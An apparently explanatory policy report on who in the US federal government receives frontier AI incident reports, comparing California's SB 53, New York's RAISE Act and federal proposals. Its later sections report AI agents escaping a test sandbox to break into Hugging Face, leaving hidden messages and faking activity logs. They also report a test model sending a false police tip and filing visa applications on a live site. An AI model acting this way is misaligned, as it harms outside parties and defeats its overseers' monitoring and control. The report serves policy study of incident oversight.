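# Who in the United States Federal Government Receives Frontier AI Incident Reports

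## What a federal recipient would do and why none exists

In frontier AI incident reporting, companies that build the most capable AI models notify a public authority when something goes seriously wrong with one. Examples include theft of the model, a user getting real help from it toward building a weapon, or the developer losing control of it. Aviation and medicine have relied on such reports for decades, because an authority that hears about one failure can sometimes prevent similar ones.

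California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents to the state. Congress has passed no comparable law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute named a body that must receive such reports, even though several federal agencies would have work to do as soon as one arrived.

### What counts as an incident

The state laws share terms from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. *Model weights* are the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer being able to see what they do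 with it. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, call the weights the crown jewels of an AI company's work.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

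The event that triggers a report is a *critical safety incident*, and it comes in four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring that behaviour out, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

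The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same list almost word for word. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes late amendments to that state's bill that narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights and quietly ran the model in its own data centre, the company would probably owe the state no report, because nobody would yet have been killed or injured.

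The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, defines "critical safety incident" differently. Three of its four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. A federal recipient would therefore receive very different reports depending on which definition applied.

### Four tests of a recipient

An effective federal recipient needs a duty to receive incident reports. Without one, an agency depends on people choosing to call and on someone there having the job of answering. A duty brings a known address, a deadline and a consequence for silence.

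A federal recipient would also need legal protection for the reports it receives. A candid report may lay out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its report to be used against it in court will have lawyers write it and will disclose little. Reports also need to be confidential for security, since a description of how an intruder accessed a model's weights could help another intruder.

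The recipient would also need authority to pass reports on, because different agencies are responsible for biological weapons, bank fraud and stolen trade secrets, and no single office could handle them all. But sharing a report makes it harder to protect, since each additional reader could leak it or use it to prosecute. A sound rule has to state who may see a report and what they may use it for.

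The last test is whether the recipient can investigate, order a fix or a halt, warn other companies and the public, or restrict exports. The Commerce Department has used its power over exports. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). In response, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global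 (2026) reported.

Commerce did all this under export rules that predate frontier AI, and the legal basis is less certain than the speed suggests. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses the unsettled question of whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

A body without such powers can still serve as a recipient if it may hand the report to one that has them. The reverse arrangement works badly, since an agency with ample powers and no reports has to wait for a press release. The American pieces lie apart in roughly this way:

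| Body | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| State offices in California and New York | A legal duty to receive reports, which public-records law does not reach | A duty to send them to Washington; access to classified intelligence |
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's voluntary testing centre | Staff who can test models, and access to new ones by agreement | Any right to demand a report or order a fix |
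| FBI | Power to investigate theft and computer crime | A rule that brings AI incidents to it |
| CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Directives to civilian agencies; warnings and help for operators of infrastructure | A duty on AI developers to report AI incidents as such |
| Sector regulators (banks, hospitals, power) | Orders and penalties for the firms they supervise | Authority over an AI developer outside their sector |
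| Commerce's export-control bureau | Licence requirements that can cut off foreign access | A reporting channel for AI incidents |

Even the states' row is still filling in. New York's law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, as IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes.

### Why Congress has not filled the gap

Bills to create a federal reporting duty exist, but none has become law. In mid-September 2026, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven, including the one with an incident-reporting requirement, had reached the House floor. After the November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described the timing and scope of any law as uncertain. On 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights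 on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals.

No federal recipient exists partly because lawmakers disagree, according to the Associated Press, about whether federal restrictions should override state standards. Bills that would create a federal reporting duty tend to raise that question too. Under both SB 53 and the New York act, the state office may accept a developer's compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of compliance with the state rule, even if the federal rule does not require reports to the state. Congress has not yet passed a statute that could qualify.

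The White House has also preferred voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for developers to show new models to the government before release, and its text says the framework is not mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In October the administration went somewhat further. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and three agencies published voluntary practices with channels for reporting incidents and near misses, according to Hoefer. But the declaration cannot by itself prevent a report from being used in court, and Congress has not set a penalty for ignoring it.

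### Two earlier attempts

For a short time the federal government did require regular reports from AI developers. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, whose text is in the Federal Register (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose a reporting requirement on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, large "dual-use" models. They had to keep the government informed about:

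- their training activities and plans, and the security around them;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. Until Commerce wrote its own thresholds, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the figure California later used), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

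The list did not include incidents as such. A company whose weights were stolen would arguably have had to revise its answer about who possessed them, but section 4.2 set no deadline for such an update and did not mention theft. It also had no confidentiality terms or rules on which agencies could see the filings. It met only one of the four tests, the one about intake, and it did so for information other than incident reports.

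Its legal basis was also thin. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for the national defence, and critics at the Mercatus Center, a research centre with free-market leanings, objected to that use of it. The objection never had to be resolved, because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He could end the reporting duty on his own because it rested on an executive order.

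The other attempt came from outside government. In June 2024, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, asked Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. Companies, researchers and the public could report hazards as well as harms to it, so a lab that found a dangerous new capability in its own model could report it before anyone got hurt.

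Croxton and colleagues wanted to house the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, because it does not regulate anyone. Their model was the confidential reporting system for aviation, which NASA runs as a neutral third party on behalf of the aviation regulator, so that pilots who admit mistakes are not reporting directly to the people who can take away their licences. Contributors could withhold their names from everyone except the hub's staff, and those who let the hub circulate redacted versions of their reports would get fuller access to everyone else's. The alternative was CISA, but Croxton and colleagues doubted that a cybersecurity agency had the expertise for harms such as weapons assistance or algorithmic discrimination.

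The proposed hub does well on protection and on passing reports along. Its staff could follow up credible threats and share them with the leadership of the Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense departments, and perhaps with the Justice Department, provided that someone took steps to limit retribution against companies that had come forward. The hub would deliberately have no power to act, and reporting to it would be voluntary. Croxton and colleagues estimated that it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year and expected that Congress would need to appropriate the money. The voluntary channels of October 2026 partly resemble the hub, but they lack the statute that was meant to guarantee its existence and confidentiality.

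### Does the report need to reach Washington?

The case for reporting to a federal agency is strongest when a foreign government steals a model's weights. A state emergency office or a financial regulator can log the report, but it cannot ask what US intelligence knows about the group responsible, pursue the intruder abroad, or block exports of the chips the stolen model would run on. The relevant information is also often secret. Under the June 2026 order, the government's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities are classified, so a state official without a clearance could have the incident report but be unable to see the government's assessment of the model.

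Harm also crosses state lines easily. In July 2026, a model being tested by Anthropic, a San Francisco company, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and they complained about the delay. Another of its test models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live U.S. State Department website. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone, so both fall outside the harm-based categories of the state laws.

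Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a federal recipient would give society a better return on the cost of incident reports. Most of that cost falls on the companies that have to produce the reports, and it is wasted if a report sits in a state agency with limited authority, where nobody can use the information. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead whenever a serious national security concern emerges, and think states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to do so.

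The opposing view is that the federal government already has what it needs. The Congressional Research Service describes federal policy as a mix of voluntary testing, partnerships with industry and the existing powers of agencies, and that mix has a reasonable defence. The FBI can investigate a theft without an AI statute. Commerce could restrict two of the most advanced models in the world with a letter. Companies do come forward. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications itself, and in July, five days after the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents had broken in. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also agreed to share information on vulnerabilities and threats with one another, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how they use this arrangement unclear. A central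 federal store of sensitive model details would also be a target, a risk that the Congressional Research Service raises about the information-sharing plans in the June order.

These are fair points about powers, and weaker ones about information. The voluntary disclosures on record are the ones companies chose to make, so they are not evidence about the incidents companies kept quiet. OpenAI made its disclosure after the victim had gone public. Arnold and Llerena add that a voluntary system penalises candour, because a company that volunteers details draws more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A bug that embarrasses nobody will probably reach the right official by phone. But a company that discovers a theft late, after assuring customers and investors that its security was sound, will find it much harder to volunteer the news, and that is the case in which the government would most need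 to know early.

Some of the industry seems to have reached a similar view. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

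## California's Office of Emergency Services and its power to forward reports

California's SB 53 was the first state law on frontier AI incidents, and its reporting duty has been in force since 1 January 2026. Reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Cal OES may pass them to the federal government. How useful this power is depends on the wording of section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code and on whether companies file any reports.

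### Filing and review

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of section 22757.13 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Under a separate rule, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day duty applies to every frontier developer, not only the "large" ones with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which have heavier obligations under SB 53. Members of the public may also file reports, and the law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models.

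Filing happens online. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a secure portal for confidential reports. A report has to contain four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use, meaning the company's own use of the model.

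A company could meet these reporting requirements in one paragraph. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would still want to know after an incident like the July breach of Hugging Face: how hard it was for the agents to escape their test environment, how long the company took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and whether any of the harm was continuing. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to, and section 22757.13 gives Cal OES no power to demand further details. A federal agency that received the report would start with the same limited information.

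Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. The section sets no deadline for the review and no criteria for deciding which reports are urgent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, still listed how to sort incident information among California's open design choices in November 2026, ten months after the duty took effect. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES.

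If a company breaks the law, the state Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million.

### Who may send a report to Washington

Under subdivision (e) of the section, either Cal OES or the Attorney General "may transmit" reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The word "may" makes forwarding optional, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described the clause as permitting transmission. No federal body has a right to see a report, and neither office has to explain a decision not to forward one.

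The clause does not name a federal agency, so Cal OES could lawfully send a report to the FBI, the Commerce Department or the Department of Agriculture. It also sets no deadline for forwarding. A company that discovers an incident on 1 March can file on 16 March, and Cal OES can then forward the report months later or not at all.

Before forwarding anything, the two offices must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but the law leaves the decision to them. National security can be a reason to forward a report or to withhold it. If a report describes how a foreign intelligence service got into a company's servers, the FBI needs it, but each extra copy gives that service another chance to steal it. The wording leans towards caution because officials must consider the risks of forwarding a report, while nothing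 expressly requires them to consider the risks of not forwarding it.

Companies file reports with Cal OES, but employee whistleblowers can report catastrophic risks to the Attorney General, who may forward their disclosures under the same clause. SB 53 also protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they take a concern about catastrophic risk directly to a federal authority. This is the only part of the law that lets information about such a risk reach a federal agency without a decision by the company or the state.

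SB 53's whistleblower protection is weak in places. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing, and that the state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. It adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee who wanted to report to the federal government would still have to work out whom to contact.

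Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they have set out in writing. Subdivision (e) covers the forwarding of incident reports and employee reports but does not mention these summaries. Another subdivision requires Cal OES to restrict reports related to internal use to personnel with a specific need to know. The most likely reading is that Cal OES has no clear authority to send the summaries to a federal agency.

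California's section appears to restrict the sharing of assessments of internal use and unreleased models, which is odd. Arnold and Llerena think these assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security, because a company's most capable models usually run inside the company first. They find it confusing that some state laws, such as Illinois's, restrict sharing them.

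### Whether a forwarded report stays confidential

Subdivision (f) exempts incident reports, employee reports and internal-use assessments from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask a state agency for its files. The section does not stop a plaintiff from demanding a report in a lawsuit or a prosecutor from using one, so it does not address the legal worries that lead companies to have lawyers draft the reports.

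The state exemption also does not apply to federal agencies. A copy held by a federal agency is generally a federal record, and a request for it falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). One of FOIA's nine exemptions covers material that another federal statute keeps secret, but Congress has not passed such a statute for frontier AI incident reports. To be withheld, a forwarded report would therefore have to qualify under another exemption.

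The most promising Freedom of Information Act exemption for these reports is the fourth, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information without that assurance also qualifies. A developer's account of how an intruder reached its model weights should easily meet the first condition. The second is less certain, because a promise in a California statute may not count as a promise by the federal agency that receives the report.

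Other FOIA exemptions depend on which agency receives the report. The FBI could withhold it if releasing it might interfere with an investigation, and an agency that properly classified the contents could withhold them. But FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. A journalist might get a page showing the date of the incident and the fact that someone was hurt, with the description of the intrusion blacked out.

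The technical details would probably stay secret, though less certainly than under a federal statute written for the purpose. The company would depend on an agency, and perhaps a court, to decide whether to withhold them after someone had requested the document. Cal OES could improve the odds by getting a written promise of confidentiality from the federal agency before sending anything. It has its own reason to get one, because California's public-records law lets an agency share an exempt record with another government body without losing the exemption if that body agrees to keep the record confidential. The same promise could serve as the assurance of privacy in the Supreme Court's test. It would not stop federal prosecutors from using the report unless they also agreed not to.

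### Federal agencies inside the intake centre

The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, or Cal-CSIC, the hub for the state government's cybersecurity work. Cal OES runs the centre under section 8586.5 of the Government Code. The version of that section on FindLaw, current to January 2026, lists sixteen organisations with representatives in the centre, four of them federal: the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. Cal-CSIC must also work closely and share cyber threat information with Homeland Security's national cybersecurity centre, which is now part of CISA.

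On paper, the FBI is already part of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but its day-to-day involvement is harder to establish. Techwire, a trade publication on California government technology, has described FBI and Homeland Security representatives as partners in the centre. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* lists only state bodies in its summary of the centre's members: the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol.

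For a theft or a hack, this route probably works where it matters most in the first hours, because Cal OES staff know whom to call and that person already has a formal connection to the centre. But membership does not give a federal representative a right to read what developers file. Section 8586.5 covers cyber threat information in general and does not mention SB 53 reports. The need-to-know rule on reports related to internal use may also apply to some incident reports, since one of the four items on the form is whether the incident involved internal use. If it does, reports of incidents inside a company's own systems, like the July breach, would be among the hardest for an FBI representative to see unless Cal OES decided to share them.

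The centre's membership also reflects its cyber mission. No federal health agency has a seat, and neither does the Commerce Department, which tests models and controls exports. The FBI investigates weapons of mass destruction, so at least one member would be suited to handle a report that a user had obtained expert help with a pathogen. However, the people who would prepare hospitals for an outbreak would have to learn of the report from someone else.

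A newer part of the same section, by contrast, restricts who may receive some information. By 1 January 2027, Cal-CSIC must write an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a set of procedures for sharing information about threats to AI systems. The playbook must require companies that sell AI services to the state to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in those services, and it may include voluntary sharing by others. Information that companies share under the playbook about technical signs of an attack, or defences against one, is confidential "notwithstanding any other law", and only approved state employees and contractors may receive it.

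A frontier developer that sells its models to California could therefore report one intrusion to the same centre twice, under two sets of rules. Cal OES could forward the SB 53 report to the FBI, but not the technical indicators in the playbook submission, which an investigator would probably find more useful. It is unclear whether the ban would also cover an indicator that appeared in both documents.

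| What Cal OES or the Attorney General receives | Who supplies it | Whether the state may send it to a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident reports | Frontier developers; members of the public | Yes, at the discretion of either office |
| Employee reports of catastrophic risk | Covered employees | Yes, on the same terms; employees may also go to a federal authority themselves |
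| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | No express power; access limited to those who need to know |
| Cyber threat indicators under the AI playbook | State AI vendors; possibly others, voluntarily | No |

### Accepting a federal rule in place of California's

Under subdivisions (h) and (i), California can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own only after Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as the substitute. The federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

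A developer that wants to use the federal substitute declares this to Cal OES. The state then treats it as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard violates California law, so the Attorney General could presumably seek penalties. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must revoke the federal document's designation if the document stops meeting the conditions.

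Including guidance documents matters because federal agencies can issue them without Congress. The voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026 might qualify if Cal OES judged them at least substantially equivalent to its own rule. A company that opted in would then face state penalties for departing from a document that federal officials treat as optional. But Cal OES could reasonably conclude that a voluntary document is not equivalent to a duty with a 15-day deadline.

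California now receives the reports and may share them. If it designated a federal rule as a substitute, a developer could report only to the federal recipient, and nothing in section 22757.13 would require that recipient to send California a copy. The state's emergency office could then learn about an incident at a San Francisco company after federal officials did, or not at all. The benefit is that a company in the middle of a crisis would file only once. California has kept this decision for itself, but preemption by Congress would take it away.

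### What California has received so far

Cal OES has not published a count of the reports it received in 2026. The best public evidence comes from a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August, whose agenda listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told the hearing that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that none of them triggered the law either.

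Lawyers and journalists disagree about why. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributed the result to an express exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. It appears only in the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, and covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. They think the harder requirement to meet is that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is difficult to argue for a break-in that injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

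The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow testified. In late August the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks much more like an attempt to subvert the developer's monitoring. Cal OES kept to its general position, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office may well be right about catastrophic risk, but under its decision agents can break into another company and hide some of what they are doing without Cal OES having anything to forward.

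It is also possible that some companies are not reporting what they should. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Few companies had a duty to report at first. On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

The first official figures should come in the annual report that Cal OES must submit to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027. The state's register of agency reports lists it as *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* and showed nothing filed as of August 2026. The report will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The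 law covers so few companies that even a total of one or two incidents might point to a particular company, so Cal OES may not be able to say much. A total of zero would mean that Cal OES had no developers' reports to forward in the law's first year.

### Intake without an emergency response

Critics of SB 53 often object to its harm thresholds and to how little Cal OES can do with the reports it receives. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no emergency response mechanism. If a company identified a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk. LawAI similarly argues that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken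 the law.

Defenders reply that the law was a first step with a different purpose. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he had worked to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign, and that he did not consider the work finished. Even this version met opposition from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which objected that it would make developers spend time and money on hypothetical risks, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state also has powers outside SB 53, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack without any SB 53 report to prompt it.

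The reply is reasonable for a law meant to inform legislators, who can wait for an annual report. It does not help much on the day of an incident, when Cal OES may hold the only government copy of a report and its most useful option is to call someone with more authority. ARI mainly objects to copying SB 53 into federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can correct a weak one quickly, whereas Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most members agree. A federal version would therefore need emergency powers from the start.

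California is already considering corrections to SB 53. In August OpenAI asked the state to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help a company notice an incident sooner, but it would not by itself add to what the company must report. In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted them by 16 November, early enough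 for a possible special session of the Legislature.

The recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as an attempt to close a "gap" in federal oversight. If the Legislature adopts them, Cal OES would receive more reports, and the state could act on the worst ones itself. The published summary does not mention the forwarding clause, so forwarding those reports to a federal agency would presumably remain optional.

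## New York's RAISE Act and a financial regulator as recipient

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which licenses and supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the version of the RAISE Act discussed here on 27 March 2026, repealing and replacing the 2025 text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as closer to California's law in its definitions but markedly different elsewhere. For example, New York's rules on sharing reports with other governments are looser.

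### Who reports, and how fast

The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer whose model is developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A company isn't exempt because its headquarters are in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. The report has the same four items as California's, and the developer may add to it later but does not have to.

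If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". This can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, so the FBI would qualify for a cyberattack or a weapons plot and could hear of the incident before New York's own office does. But the developer picks the authority, and a call to a city police department might also satisfy the clause. The developer must still file the 72-hour report, according to DFS guidance summarised in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

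The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller companies have the same reporting duty, but the act's penalty section does not cover them.

### The new office

Reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, with help from the state's technology office and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

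DIGIT's online portal opened on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. They must file a disclosure statement that names their owners and three contacts, who must answer inquiries about the act from DIGIT "or other governmental entities". The state will publish a list of registered developers without the contact details, so a federal official who needed to reach a company at night would have to get the names from DIGIT, ideally well before an emergency. DFS divides the office's running costs among the large developers.

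DIGIT may write regulations, and the act suggests that it consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information", which Cal OES cannot demand. For now, the practical instructions come largely from DFS guidance, such as a rule that large developers file their summaries of risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

### What DIGIT may pass on

Under section 1422(5) of the act, DIGIT "may transmit" incident reports "to other governmental entities at their discretion". As in California's law, the word "may" makes this optional, so New York does not require anyone to inform the federal government. New York's clause, unlike California's, doesn't mention the federal government, but the natural reading includes it because nothing limits "governmental entities" to state bodies. On the same reading, DIGIT could send a report to a foreign regulator.

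New York's clause differs from California's in three other ways that affect a federal agency.

The first difference is what officials weigh before sharing a report. DIGIT "may consider" risks such as exposing trade secrets, while California's officials must "strongly consider" them. DIGIT's main list of factors includes the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies, which are mostly reasons to share. Sharing is still optional, but a DIGIT official who wants to call the FBI faces fewer obstacles than a California official would.

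New York also lets DIGIT share summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, which California's forwarding clause leaves out. A federal agency might learn from one of these summaries that an unreleased model had become dangerous, months before anything went wrong. DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to limit the summaries to people authorised to know, but its express power to transmit them implies that it can authorise a federal reader.

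New York, like California, may let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if one is ever adopted. But a developer that does so must send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. If both states accepted the same federal rule, only New York would be sure of receiving the reports.

The act's only guidance on where DIGIT should send reports is that it "shall consider" transmitting them to the state Attorney General, who sues developers for penalties and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A company will draft its reports with the Attorney General in mind, whether or not a federal agency ever sees them.

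New York's act offers a federal agency little confidentiality protection. It exempts reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law, including copies that DIGIT has sent to another governmental entity, so a state police force that receives a copy can refuse to release it. But like California's exemption, New York's does not bind federal agencies or keep reports out of court.

A smaller problem is that the exemption for internal-use assessments refers to section 1421, but developers file summaries of those assessments under section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error and protect the summaries anyway, since the act requires DIGIT to let companies submit them confidentially, but a company's lawyers would prefer not to rely on that.

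### What a bank regulator brings

DFS has long experience with urgent reports from companies. Section 500.17 of its 2017 cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, gives banks, insurers and other licensed firms 72 hours to notify the department after determining that a serious cyber incident has occurred. They must then supply any further information DFS requests and update it as they learn more. These follow-up requirements, which apply even to small insurers, are stricter than the state's rule for companies that lose control of a frontier model.

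DFS also works closely with federal regulators. New York charters banks that the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also supervises, and state and federal examiners inspect many of these banks together or take turns. They share examination reports, which state and federal law strongly protect. It seems New York could pass an AI incident report to the federal government through this relationship.

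Section 500.17 has limited reach over frontier AI developers because it binds firms that need a licence or similar authorisation under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws, and training a frontier model does not require one. It covers some incidents at AI companies indirectly. If a hacker broke into a developer that processed a bank's data and the intrusion seriously disrupted the bank, the bank would have to notify DFS, because the rule covers incidents at a firm's suppliers. The same can apply to a firm's affiliates, which matters because some technology groups own licensed payment companies. The test is the effect on the licensed firm, so a bank would have nothing to report if thieves copied a developer's model weights but left its customers' data alone.

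A bank that suffers a serious cyber incident notifies both DFS and its federal regulator, which has its own reporting rule. State and federal examiners can share information afterwards, but the federal agency doesn't depend on a state official to decide to forward the notice. Frontier developers have no comparable federal regulator to receive a second notice.

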